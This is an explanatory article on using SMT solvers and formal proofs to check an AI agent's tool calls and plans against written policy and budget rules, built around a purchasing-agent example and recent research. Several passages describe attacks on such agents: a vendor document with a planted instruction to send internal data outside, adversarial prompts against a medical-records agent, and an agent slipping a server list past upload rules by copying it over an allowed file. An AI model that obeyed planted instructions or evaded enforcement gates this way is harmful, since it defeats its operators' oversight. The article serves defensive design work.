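# Formal verification of an AI agent's planned actions against policy and budget

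## Agents, rules, budgets and solvers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to microprocessors, compilers and railway signalling, where testing alone would leave too many cases untried. Researchers now also apply it to one narrow part of AI agents, the actions an agent is about to take. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is one request to an outside function, with its arguments, such as placing an order for $900 or deleting a named server. Before the request takes effect, a separate program can check it against the policy, which is the set of rules the agent must obey, and against a budget, which caps the money, tokens, time or calls the agent may use over a period. Once people have written the rules and limits as logical formulas, that check can amount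 to a proof.

### A purchasing agent

Take a company that lets an agent buy supplies. The agent has a budget of $5,000, and earlier orders, fees included, have already committed $3,200 of it. The company has written three rules:

- R1: The agent buys from approved suppliers only.
- R2: An order above $1,000 needs a manager's approval, on record before the agent places the order.
- R3: Total commitments, including a card fee of 0 to 3% on each order, never exceed $5,000.

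The agent intends to place an order of $900 and then one of $850, both with approved suppliers. Nobody knows the exact fee on either order beforehand, only its range, and the two fee rates may differ. These two tool calls, in sequence, form a plan. A plan may also contain conditions, such as sending the second order only if the first supplier confirms a delivery date. The company wants to know whether this plan could break a rule before it spends any money.

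### From a task to tool calls

The language model inside such an agent cannot operate the purchasing system directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model emits a structured request, ordinary code outside the model runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same kind of exchange, in which a JSON schema (a machine-readable list of argument names and types) defines each function. For the company above, the schema might define a function called place_order that takes a supplier and an amount. To request a purchase, the model would write only a few lines of text that name the function and fill in those two fields.

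A surrounding program, the harness, repeats this exchange until the task is over. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains agents to call a solver as a tool, describes one such loop. In each round, the model receives the whole conversation so far: the system prompt, the user's problem, the model's own earlier turns and the result of every earlier tool call. If the model answers with a tool call, the harness runs it with a 30-second time limit and a 256-megabyte memory limit, then adds the output to the conversation. The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the model produces an attempt without a tool call or outputs an explicit finish marker.

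There is always a moment between an agent's request and its effect. A component that allows or blocks the call at that point is an enforcement point, and every method of checking agents' actions before they happen depends on having one. Such checks are useful because language models generate plans by statistical pattern matching rather than sound logical inference, as Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. A plan can read fluently and still put its steps in a forbidden order, such as accessing data before authenticating.

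### Rules in the prompt, and a second model as judge

The easiest way to make an agent follow a policy is to put the policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested this approach on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids and the agent should refuse. Each agent attempted every task four times and passed a task only if all four attempts succeeded. With the policy in the prompt and no other control, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 18 of the 24 tasks (75%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 23 (96%).

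Kang and colleagues then placed a second model between the agent and the tools. It received the full dialogue, the policy and a checklist for each tool, and it allowed or blocked each call that would change data. All three agents now passed 24 out of 24.

That is a good result, and it may be good enough for many uses, but it is still a frequency observed over 96 runs per agent. If the true failure rate were 3% per run and the runs were independent, 96 runs without a failure would occur about one time in twenty. Four attempts at the same task are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The score also depended on what the judge was given. When Kang and colleagues gave it the raw policy without the checklist, Sonnet stayed at 96% and Gemini at 75%, the same as with no judge. Newer models will probably score higher, but their scores will still be observed frequencies.

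Builders of such judges tend to concede this. The ethics statement of *PolicyGuide* (2026), which also uses a model to verify compliance, describes the system as "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee" and advises against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, also write that putting rules in the prompt becomes more brittle as policies grow longer and offers no way to check a proposed call against all the requirements before it runs.

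Policies are harder to enforce when someone deliberately attacks the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent summarizing a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. Telling the model in its prompt to ignore instructions inside documents may help, but Palumbo and colleagues class this as a best-effort heuristic, because the model receives the rule and the planted text in the same conversation. A judge that reads the dialogue could in principle be manipulated in the same way. Kang and colleagues report that their judge kept its refusal accuracy under three adversarial probes, but this doesn't establish that it would resist other attacks.

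An agent that tries to follow a policy can still violate it if it lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes cases in which the facts that decide whether an action is allowed never appear in the agent's context. If a supplier lost its approval last week and no tool result mentions it, the purchasing agent can read R1 carefully and still break it. A check outside the agent can catch this if it has access to the current supplier register, but a solver using an outdated register would also pass the order.

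A language model judge can check the dialogue for procedural steps, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a booking, which is an advantage over a formula that covers only an order's supplier and amount. Kang and colleagues count about two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy as procedural.

### What an SMT solver decides

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether a formula whose variables are all true-or-false is satisfiable. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles formulas over numbers, strings and other data, where a theory such as arithmetic defines what symbols like + and ≤ mean. Z3 and cvc5 are two widely used SMT solvers.

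Most of these solvers combine a search procedure for pure logic, which treats each arithmetic statement as a true-or-false variable, with a specialized procedure that checks whether the chosen truth values are consistent with arithmetic. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction by Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner, gives a small example. The formula states that a is not at least 3, and also that a is at least 3 or at least 5. If p stands for "a ≥ 3" and q for "a ≥ 5", the search can satisfy the logic by setting p to false and q to true. The arithmetic procedure rejects this assignment, since no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and adds the clause "p or not q". No assignment now satisfies every clause, so the solver reports that the formula has no solution. On realistic inputs the two procedures alternate many times, but the process ends because the number of distinct statements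 is finite.

A solver of this kind looks for a single case, but it can check a rule about all cases because a claim holds in every case exactly when its negation holds in none. Lecture slides from SRI, a research institute in California, use the claim that if x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1, then x + y ≥ 2. To prove it, one gives the solver x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and the negated conclusion, x + y < 2. No values satisfy all three, so the claim is proved. If the conclusion had been x + y ≥ 3, the solver could have returned the counterexample x = 1 and y = 1.

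For an agent's action the query has the same shape:

facts AND action AND NOT rule

For R3 in the purchasing example, the facts are that $3,200 is committed and that each fee rate is between 0 and 3%. The action is the order being checked. The negated rule is that the total exceeds $5,000. The solver searches for fee rates that satisfy all these conditions at once.

The solver can give three answers, which *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines for the input language that solvers share. The answer "unsat", for unsatisfiable, means the solver has established that no values satisfy the formulas, so no case they describe breaks the rule. The limit to described cases is serious, because if someone mistranslates the rule into logic, the proof will be sound but about the wrong rule. Some solvers, including cvc5, can also write out the proof as a certificate for independent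 checking.

The answer "sat" means that the values exist, and the solver can print them as a counterexample, such as fee rates at which the order would push the total past the limit. This is more useful than a bare refusal because a person or the agent can see what to change.

The third answer is "unknown". cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* gives two usual causes. Either the solver hit a time or memory limit, or its method is incomplete for that kind of formula, which can happen when formulas contain quantifiers such as "for every supplier". After "unknown", a solver may still print values on request, but the standard requires those values to satisfy the formulas only after "sat". The values may therefore not be a real counterexample, and an "unknown" answer does not prove anything.

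Winston and colleagues instead give Z3 the facts, the call and the rule without negating it, so "sat" permits the call and "unsat" blocks it. The two forms agree when the facts determine whether the rule is satisfied, but can differ when they don't. Suppose the record does not show whether a manager approved a $1,200 order. Without negation, the solver can set the approval to true, which satisfies the rule and lets the order through. In the negated form, it can set the approval to false and return that as a counterexample.

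Not every gate needs a solver, because ordinary code can evaluate a rule when all the relevant values are known. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates on tool calls and verifies the compiled rules in milliseconds, using only set operations on names from the tools' published definitions. Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a rule language from database research. A solver is worth the added complexity when a value is unknown, like the card fee, because one query then covers every rate in the range rather than a sample.

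### Policy, action or plan

Verification can check the policy itself before any agent runs under it. In a conceptual design for cloud customers, Oracle says such an analysis looks for conflicts between rules, rules that can never apply, missing cases and redundancy. The purchasing company could check, without examining a particular order, whether its rules taken together still permit any order above $1,000.

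The solver can also check a single action. It receives a specific tool call and the current facts, and checks whether placing this $900 order now could violate R1, R2 or R3. The result applies only to that call and the state of the world described by those facts.

A check of the whole plan considers both orders before the first is sent. If an agent instead submits its calls to a gate one by one, a block halfway through prevents the violation but can leave the agent with money already spent and no good way back. This is the main argument for verifying plans in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The plans in that paper are graphs, with tool calls on the arrows and conditions that select the branch, so the proof has to hold along every path the agent might take.

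Whichever of these one verifies, the proof does not cover the language model. Oracle states that checking structured plans against formal policies does not show the AI model to be correct. Palumbo and colleagues go further and treat the model as an untrusted black box that may attempt anything. If it tries to send an email after reading a poisoned document, their monitor can check the attempt using the email and the events before it, without an explanation of why the model made it. A company can therefore swap one model for another without redoing the proofs about its rules. However, a proof of compliance does not guarantee that the agent will do its job, or do it well.

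### History

James Anderson's 1972 security study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a component outside the distrusted program that every access request must pass through. The program cannot tamper with the monitor, which is small enough for people to analyse completely. In George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997), the supplier of an untrusted program attaches a proof that it obeys the host's safety policy. The host only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Theorem provers had used solvers since the late 1970s, and program verifiers adopted them later. In the late 2010s, Amazon Web Services began translating its customers' cloud access policies into SMT formulas to check, for example, whether a policy opens stored data to the public. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) compiled company policy documents into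 guard code that runs before each of an agent's tool calls. In March 2026, Winston and colleagues used the Z3 solver to check tool calls before they run. In June, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) recommended formal logic to start-ups as a way to control what agents do, in *Prove It Part 2* on Amazon's own site.

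## Turning written rules into formulas

In the purchasing example, the company wrote R2 as a sentence, but the solver receives it as a formula. Formalization is the translation of the written policy into formulas, which together form the specification. It can be done by people, by a language model, or by a model whose draft people correct. Mistakes in this step carry over into every later check, including checks of whole plans such as Soteria's.

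### Formalizing R2

R2, the rule that an order above $1,000 needs a manager's approval on record beforehand, combines four requirements that can fail separately. An approval must exist, a manager must have given it, it must cover this order, and the register must show it before the order goes out.

Splitting the sentence also shows where it is unclear. "Above $1,000" might or might not include the card fee, which at 3% raises a $980 order to $1,009.40. It is also unclear whether R2 applies to two $600 orders that the agent sends to the same supplier within a minute. A solver can't settle these questions, so the purchasing department has to, and it should write the answers into both the policy and the formula. Suppose it decides that the fee doesn't count and that R2 applies to each order separately.

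The next step is to choose variables and find a source for each one.

| Variable | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|
| amount | number | the amount argument of place_order |
| order_time | time | the clock at the enforcement point |
| approved | true or false | whether the approvals register has an entry for this order |
| by_manager | true or false | the staff directory, looked up for the person who made the entry |
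| approval_time | time | the timestamp of the entry |

Only the amount comes from the agent. If place_order had an "approved" argument, the agent could set it to true and the proof would succeed. When a language model does the translating, it also needs a plain-language description of each variable. Buliani and colleagues call these descriptions the most important factor in the accuracy of Amazon's own service, because a vague description makes the model guess which variable a phrase refers to.

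With the variables in place, the formula is short:

amount > 1000 IMPLIES (approved AND by_manager AND approval_time < order_time)

An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so a $900 order satisfies the formula with or without an approval.

It is easy to make small mistakes when translating a rule into a formula. Someone could write "at least 1000" instead of "above 1000", or leave out the time comparison, so that an approval recorded after the order also counts. To find such errors, people write concrete cases, label each with the decision they want, and compare the labels with the formula's results. In these cases, we assume that every approval comes from a manager.

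| Case | Correct decision | With "at least $1,000" | Without the time comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900, no approval | allow | allow | allow |
| $1,000, no approval | allow | block | allow |
| $1,200, no approval | block | block | block |
| $1,200, approval at 9:00, order at 10:00 | allow | allow | allow |
| $1,200, order at 10:00, approval at 11:00 | block | block | allow |

Testing only a small order, a large unapproved order and a large approved order would reveal neither mistranslation. The boundary error is less worrying because it blocks a legitimate order, and somebody will complain. The missing time comparison may go unnoticed for a long time. It does no harm at a gate that checks the register just before each call, because any approval found there came before the call. But if the company reuses the formula to check a whole plan, a plan that places the order before asking for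 approval will pass.

A solver can help compare two candidate formulas by searching for values that make one true and the other false. If one formula requires approval for orders above $1,000 and the other for orders of at least $1,000, the solver would return an unapproved order of exactly $1,000. A person still has to decide whether that order should be allowed.

### Where the values come from

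R2 is fairly easy to turn into a formula because each of its variables has an obvious source. A limit on the quantity per order would be even easier because it needs only the arguments of the pending call. R3 depends on earlier calls because the gate must account for what previous orders committed. A rule that the customer must confirm a purchase depends on the conversation. A rule such as "buy only what the team needs" requires judgement, and no database field records whether a purchase is needed.

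Kang and colleagues audited the airline policy in τ²-bench and found that 29 of its 43 requirements can't be checked from the pending call alone, because they depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. A gate could decide the other 14 without either. Some of the 29 concern lookups the agent must make before it acts, which a gate could check with a log of earlier calls. Others concern the customer's consent, which only the dialogue would show.

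Kang and colleagues prove that more computation can't make up for the missing information. Suppose the agent makes the same booking call in two conversations, once after an explicit confirmation and once without it. A gate that receives only the call has to treat both alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Their experiments fit this. When they removed the dialogue from the input of their language model judge, GPT 5.4 failed all 104 runs on tasks that required a booking or another change, compared with a 26% success rate when the judge had the dialogue. They also tested compiled guard code without access to the dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5 of the 26 tasks of this kind in all four attempts with the guard, down from 13 without the guard.

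A solver can enforce a rule about the conversation if another component first turns the conversation into a true-or-false variable. The proof then depends on that component, which may be crude. According to Kang and colleagues, Palumbo and colleagues' published airline policy searches the messages for keywords from hand-tuned lists, and the search fails when a customer phrases things differently.

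*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) does something similar for an agent that works with medical records. The policy requires the user to confirm an allergy review before the agent orders medication. The variable for this confirmation becomes true when an earlier user message matches a pattern of words such as "checked", "verified" or "none". A doctor who writes "I checked the dosage" might well set it to true without confirming an allergy review.

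The same policy tells the agent to retrieve only the data it needs, which is a matter of judgement. Mondl and colleagues turned this into a rule against queries for more than 50 records, a threshold they call a heuristic. The rule catches a request for 10,000 records, but a query for 50 records that nobody needs breaks the policy even though it satisfies the formula. They wrote no formulas for four of the policy's eight sections, on matters such as how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning, because a rule engine would have nothing definite to test.

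### Two error rates that measure different things

Dantas and colleagues, who call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language were semantically correct. Amazon claims up to 99% accuracy for its service. Both figures come from experiments, but neither measures how often a model would mistranslate a rule like R2.

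The low figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models an English description of a planning problem's starting arrangement and goal, and asked for the same problem in PDDL, a standard language for automated planners. In the three toy domains they used, a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles. Since one problem has many correct PDDL versions, they converted each answer and its reference solution into graphs and tested whether the graphs had the same structure. Without examples or extra training, GPT-4o produced PDDL that a program could parse in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but that matched the description in only 24.8%. The 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B after the researchers trained it on the task.

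These models are now several generations old, and the test was strict in a way that matters little for R2. An answer counted as correct only if the entire problem was right, and nearly every problem in the dataset contained more than 20 separate facts. Many failures also came from one mistake, declaring types for objects in domains that have no types. An automatic check against the list of allowed declarations could catch that. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is the more lasting finding, because it shows that a solver's acceptance of a formula is weak evidence that the formula has the right meaning.

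The more recent *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports much higher scores on cleaner data. It translates English requirements into a temporal logic, which can state the order of events, such as approval before purchase. It reached 96.4% and 100% on two strict datasets. Before the evaluation, its developers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. That is a sensible way to test a translator, but a company can't discard the ambiguous parts of its policy. For driving laws, *NeuroSTAR* reports that the main limitation was vocabulary, because the available variables did not cover the terms of the law. In the purchasing example, this failure would occur in the table of variables, before anyone writes a formula.

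Amazon's figure is for Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. A language model first turns the policy document into variables and formulas, which domain experts can correct. Other models then translate each of the chatbot's answers into premises and a conclusion, and an SMT solver decides whether the conclusion follows from the policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first published in November 2025) reports the service's performance on 1,689 decisions from a dataset called ConditionalQA-logic. Of these, 1,131 concerned answers that were in fact valid.

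| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Invalid answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

An and colleagues define soundness in this table as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, including the many cases in which the system approved nothing. This differs from the term's meaning in logic, and a service that never approved any answer would have a soundness of 100%. Precision is the share of approvals that were right. The paper gives it as 94.4%, since 10 of 179 approvals were wrong. Buliani and colleagues write that over 99% of the answers their system flagged as valid on this benchmark were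 valid. That describes precision, so they seem to have quoted the wrong quantity or a different run.

The low number of approvals also matters to a company that wants a gate in front of an agent. When three translations had to agree, the service approved 15% of the valid answers. A single model acting as judge approved 55% of them, and its approvals were almost as reliable, though it let through nearly five times as many invalid answers in total. Whether the stricter setting is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong approval could do. The experiment tested statements about a policy, whereas a tool call arrives as structured data, so an amount like $900 needs no translation. A gate for tool calls could therefore do better than the results in this table, as long as its rules don't depend on the conversation.

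### Comparing independent translations

Requiring three translations to agree helps guard against mistranslation. The service has several models translate the same answer, and the solver checks which translations logically support one another, so differences in wording or the order of terms don't count as disagreement. If too few agree, the service reports the answer as ambiguous and shows two readings and a case where they differ.

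According to the table, the agreement requirement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and right approvals from 317 to 169. Because it removed a somewhat larger share of the wrong approvals, precision rose by about two percentage points. Models with similar training may misread a sentence in the same way, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the translation is correct. The comparison also applies only to the chatbot's answer. If the formula for the policy is wrong, even three perfect translations of the answer will be checked against the wrong rule.

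*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies cross-checking to the rules themselves, to build test cases for agents from procedural manuals, some more than 50 pages long. One example is a procurement manual under which an employee should take hardware from the warehouse if it is in stock and order it only if it is not. For a given scenario, such as a request for a monitor that is in stock, a language model writes a list of checks on the agent's tool calls. One check might forbid any purchase order, and another might require the agent to look at the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor.

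Separately, a language model writes a world model of the same part of the manual, listing the possible states and how each tool call changes them. A program turns the checks and the world model into formulas, and an SMT solver looks for sequences of calls, up to a fixed length, on which they disagree. If a sequence passes all the checks but the world model forbids it, either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict. If the world model allows a sequence that fails a check, the check may be too strict or the world model too permissive. The system feeds these disagreements back for repair, and a person steps in only if the repair fails.

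For R2, this would expose a missing time comparison if only one of the two descriptions had left it out, because the solver would return a plan that orders first and obtains approval later. If both descriptions had misread "above $1,000" as "at least $1,000", the solver would not find the error, so Anand and colleagues do not treat the world model as ground truth. Their method produced 285 accepted test tasks in six domains, but that count doesn't measure how many of them match the manual.

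### Checking a formula against examples

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) tests formulas on concrete examples, much as people often try an equation for a word problem on a few easy numbers. In this method, called Semantic Self-Verification, a language model writes a formula for each constraint and then, from the English text, one example that the constraint should allow and one that it should forbid. The solver checks that the formula is satisfiable together with the allowed example and unsatisfiable together with the forbidden one.

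A puzzle from the American law school admission test shows how a concrete example can expose a faulty formula. In the puzzle, Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might formalize this as "there is some type that they don't both repair", when the condition should hold for every type. The rule forbids both of them from repairing televisions, so the solver should find that case impossible. Under the faulty formula it finds the case possible, since they may not both repair radios, and the check fails. The model then gets the failing example and tries to correct the formula.

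Using GPT-4, the method answered 71.3% of 230 such questions correctly, compared with 43.0% for the best earlier system. The formulas passed every check on only 21.7% of the questions, about 50, leaving the rest unverified. Of the answers to those 50, 94.0% were correct, or 100% after errors in the dataset were fixed. Passing every check is therefore a useful signal, but 50 questions without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. Raza and Milic-Frayling say that no check between natural and formal language can give a formal guarantee, because natural language is often ambiguous.

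The method would probably miss both mistranslations of R2. A natural pair of examples would be a $500 order without approval, which the rule allows, and a $1,500 order without approval, which it forbids. Both faulty formulas classify these orders correctly. Only an example at exactly $1,000, or one with a late approval, would reveal an error, and a model that has misread the rule is not especially likely to generate one.

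### Review by people

Somebody who knows what the company wants can catch a misreading that all the models share by going through the policy clause by clause and comparing each sentence with its formula. Automated Reasoning checks support this by displaying the rules in plain English for people who don't read logic. The English comes from fixed templates instead of a language model, so it can't deviate from the formula. The boundary error in R2 would appear there as something like "if the amount is at least 1000", next to a policy sentence with the word "above". The missing time comparison would be harder to spot, because the reviewer would have to notice an omission instead of a wrong phrase.

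Testing can help catch omissions. An and colleagues use the solver to generate cases from the policy formulas, each with the outcome that the formulas provably imply. A reviewer who sees "order at 10:00, approval at 11:00, permitted" can object without understanding the formula. An and colleagues write that carefully inspecting every rule gives strong assurance but becomes difficult when many complex rules interact.

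Experimental evidence suggests that people reviewing rules without aids make many mistakes, even with the kind of material trained readers usually handle. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people who review changes to cloud access policies, which are already in a formal language. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 93% with a tool that computes which requests a policy allows and summarizes them in readable form. The tool uses a language model to simplify the summary, measures how closely the result matches the policy, and falls back on the exact version if the match is too poor. These figures concern one sub-task and shouldn't be generalized to all review, but they suggest that a company should show its reviewers what a rule permits as well as the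 rule itself.

### An 88-rule medical policy

The study by Mondl and colleagues at the security company Sondera takes a whole policy from text to enforcement. It builds on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up and enter data in electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so an earlier research group wrote one with 88 rules from a GPT-5.2 draft and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues wanted to cover more of the policy automatically.

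In their pipeline, Gemini 3 Pro writes rules in Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon. A conventional program then checks them for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect, and sends errors back up to three times. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text. Each finished rule includes the number of the policy section it came from, which makes clause-by-clause review much easier. Claude Opus 4.7 also transcribed constraints from the earlier group's tool code. Of the 29 rules that blocked something in the tests, 15 came from the policy and 14 from that code.

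The researchers then replayed recorded agent runs through the rules. In the adversarial runs, where prompts tried to manipulate the agent into violations, the rules blocked all 99 runs that contained an attempt to write to the records. Sondera (2026) announced that the rules had blocked every "adversarial unsafe write attempt", but the paper's count includes any adversarial run that contained a write, without a separate judgement that the write was unsafe.

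The score of 99 out of 99 is hard to interpret because the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 runs with a write on ordinary tasks, or 98%. A single rule forbidding all writes would have earned the same score. Many of the blocks on ordinary tasks may be correct, because the policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before any write, and the two rules on confirmation fired most often, 416 times each. In a replay, the agent can't respond to a block by asking for confirmation. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured how much the rules enforce, not whether the agent can still do its work.

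Their appendix also documents a mistranslation. The policy lets the agent mark a request as urgent if the user asks for that. An earlier version of the rule blocked all urgent requests, and the researchers replaced it with one that checks the user's messages for urgency. The faulty rule was well formed and contradicted no other rule, so a syntax or consistency check would not have caught it. A labelled case in which the user asks for an urgent test and the gate should allow it would have exposed the error. The replay would be far more informative if it included a set of such cases, in which the policy permits the write and every confirmation is in place.

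## Checking the rules before any agent runs under them

A reviewer can compare each rule with its formula and still miss problems that arise when the rules are combined. A solver can search for these problems before the company deploys an agent, because it doesn't need a real order to check. The query for an agent's action contained one specific order. If the amount, supplier and approval are left as unknowns instead, the solver searches every order an agent could place.

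### Questions about a rule set

In these queries, x stands for any request that an agent could make.

| Question | Query | If "sat" | If "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do rules A and B conflict? | A permits x AND B forbids x | they disagree on x | they never disagree |
| Can rule A ever apply? | x meets the conditions of A | A applies to x | A has no effect |
| Does the new version permit anything the old one refused? | new version permits x AND old version refuses x | x is newly possible | the new version permits nothing extra |
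| Can a named bad outcome be reached? | the policy permits x AND x is the bad outcome | x brings it about | the policy excludes it |

Each query also includes background facts, for example that amounts are positive. If those facts contradict one another, no request can satisfy them and every query returns "unsat", so the policy appears to exclude every bad outcome. A first query containing only the background facts should return "sat", which confirms that they are consistent.

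AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of ordinary errors in rules for a customer service agent. The rules are written in Cedar, the authorization language from the medical records study. One rule can never apply because it permits refunds only when the customer's tier is both gold and platinum, where its author meant "or". Another permits a discount when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order. In a third example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Since a prohibition overrides a permission in Cedar, gold customers never get the small refunds. AWS runs this analysis when someone attaches rules to its gateway for agents' tool calls, and rejects the rules if it detects an error.

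To compare two versions of a policy fully, the solver has to run the third query in both directions. AWS distinguishes four results: the versions are equivalent, the new one is more permissive, the new one is less permissive, or each permits something the other refuses. People often misjudge which result an edit will produce. In one AWS example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an edit limits that exclusion to orders above 200 units. The edit makes the rule more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused, now gets the discount.

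### An exception for urgent orders

Suppose the purchasing department adds the sentence "Urgent orders need no approval" to R2. Translated literally, the sentence has no effect as a constraint, because it requires nothing of an order and so every order satisfies it. The solver would find no conflict, and R2 would still block urgent orders that lack approval.

The translation has to record what each rule decides about approval. R2 requires one when the amount is above $1,000, and the exception waives it when the order is urgent. The solver then looks for an order on which they disagree and which has no valid approval:

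amount > 1000 AND urgent AND NOT (approved AND by_manager AND approval_time < order_time)

The solver can return amount = 1200, urgent = true and approved = false. R2 blocks this order, but the exception allows it. The solver could also have returned another amount, such as $1,001.

The department now has to decide which rule takes priority. If R2 does, the exception is useless, because it then affects only orders up to $1,000, which never needed approval. A comparison of the policy with and without the exception would return "unsat" in both directions. If the exception takes priority, R2 becomes:

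(amount > 1000 AND NOT urgent) IMPLIES (approved AND by_manager AND approval_time < order_time)

This version now permits the urgent $1,200 order and refuses nothing that the old R2 permitted, which is what the department wanted. But if the department also checks whether an order above $1,000 can go out without a manager's approval, the solver will return "sat" with a counterexample in which urgent is true. This is a problem if "urgent" is an argument of place_order, because the agent can then exempt any order from approval by calling it urgent. The company could require a manager to mark orders as urgent, but then the exception would save hardly any work.

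### Google's verifier for CEL

In August 2026, Google released a verifier that runs such queries with the Z3 solver. It checks expressions written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions such as which programs a cluster of servers may run. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents it mainly as a check on policies that agents write, because an agent may write a policy that passes every existing test but fails on other inputs.

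The announcement includes an example about port numbers, which identify services on a computer. An engineer assumes that every request uses either a low port, under 80, or a high port, over 1024, and writes this condition, in which "||" means "or":

request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80

The solver can test whether the condition always holds by searching for a port above 80 that is not above 1024. The verifier reports a violation and gives port 81 as the counterexample, though any port from 81 to 1024 would have worked. The example also contains a boundary error like the one in R2, because "under 80" excludes port 80 and the formula includes it. The verifier can't detect this error because it receives only the formula.

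In Google's other examples, the verifier compares versions of a rule and searches for bad outcomes. In one, an agent tidies up a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production and accidentally removes a pair of parentheses. The verifier finds that the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. In another, the author of a longer policy states that an unapproved request from a non-administrator must be refused. The verifier finds that an earlier condition admits any privileged program into production without checking for approval.

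The verifier reports "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a custom function it has no model of. Google claims that every violation the verifier does report is therefore real, but the announcement gives no figures on how often it returns "Inconclusive" for policies people actually use. To limit computation, users can also restrict how deeply the verifier examines nested data, so a "Verified" result may hold only up to that depth.

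### Rules that depend on earlier actions

All these queries concern one request at a time. An agent with access to a command line can get around the rules in several steps that each look harmless. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report to an outside site but must not send out the company's list of servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list over it, and uploads the same file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that examines only the command must treat them alike.

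Tether's policies carry a state from one action to the next. Each file has a confidentiality label (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, from lowest to highest) and a label for whether its content is trusted. The agent's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has the same two labels. The state also records whether the agent has administrator rights. When the agent copies a file, the copy gets the original's label. When it reads a file, the context's confidentiality label rises to the file's if that is higher. A single rule that only Public files may leave the machine then blocks the second upload, however many times the agent copies the file first.

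The question about a bad outcome now covers sequences of actions:

an allowed starting state AND any sequence of permitted actions AND a bad final state

Sistla and colleagues use induction, because trying sequences of one action, then two, then three would never finish. They show that the starting state is acceptable and that no permitted action leads from an acceptable state to a bad one, so no sequence of permitted actions of any length can reach a bad state.

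One requirement is that the context's label never rises to Secret. Of the model's eleven kinds of action, only reading from a file and receiving data from the network can raise this label, and the policy refuses both when the source is Secret. When the policy permits one of them, the new label is the higher of the context's label and the source's, so a context that was at most Sensitive before the action is still at most Sensitive afterward. The other nine kinds of action don't change the label, and neither does a refused action. A context that starts at or below Sensitive therefore never reaches Secret, however many actions the agent takes.

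Sistla and colleagues state such requirements, called invariants, in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. A language model writes the proof. Lean rejects the proof if it contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the model. When the proof fails, the model proposes a sequence of actions as a counterexample, and Lean can confirm that the sequence ends in a state that violates the invariant. If neither attempt succeeds within the search budget, it remains unknown whether the invariant holds.

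For a policy with 24 rules, they proved seven invariants:

- If the context contains no Secret data at the start, none ever enters it.
- Once the agent has observed Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, the policy denies every attempt to gain higher privileges.
- The agent can't change, create or delete protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
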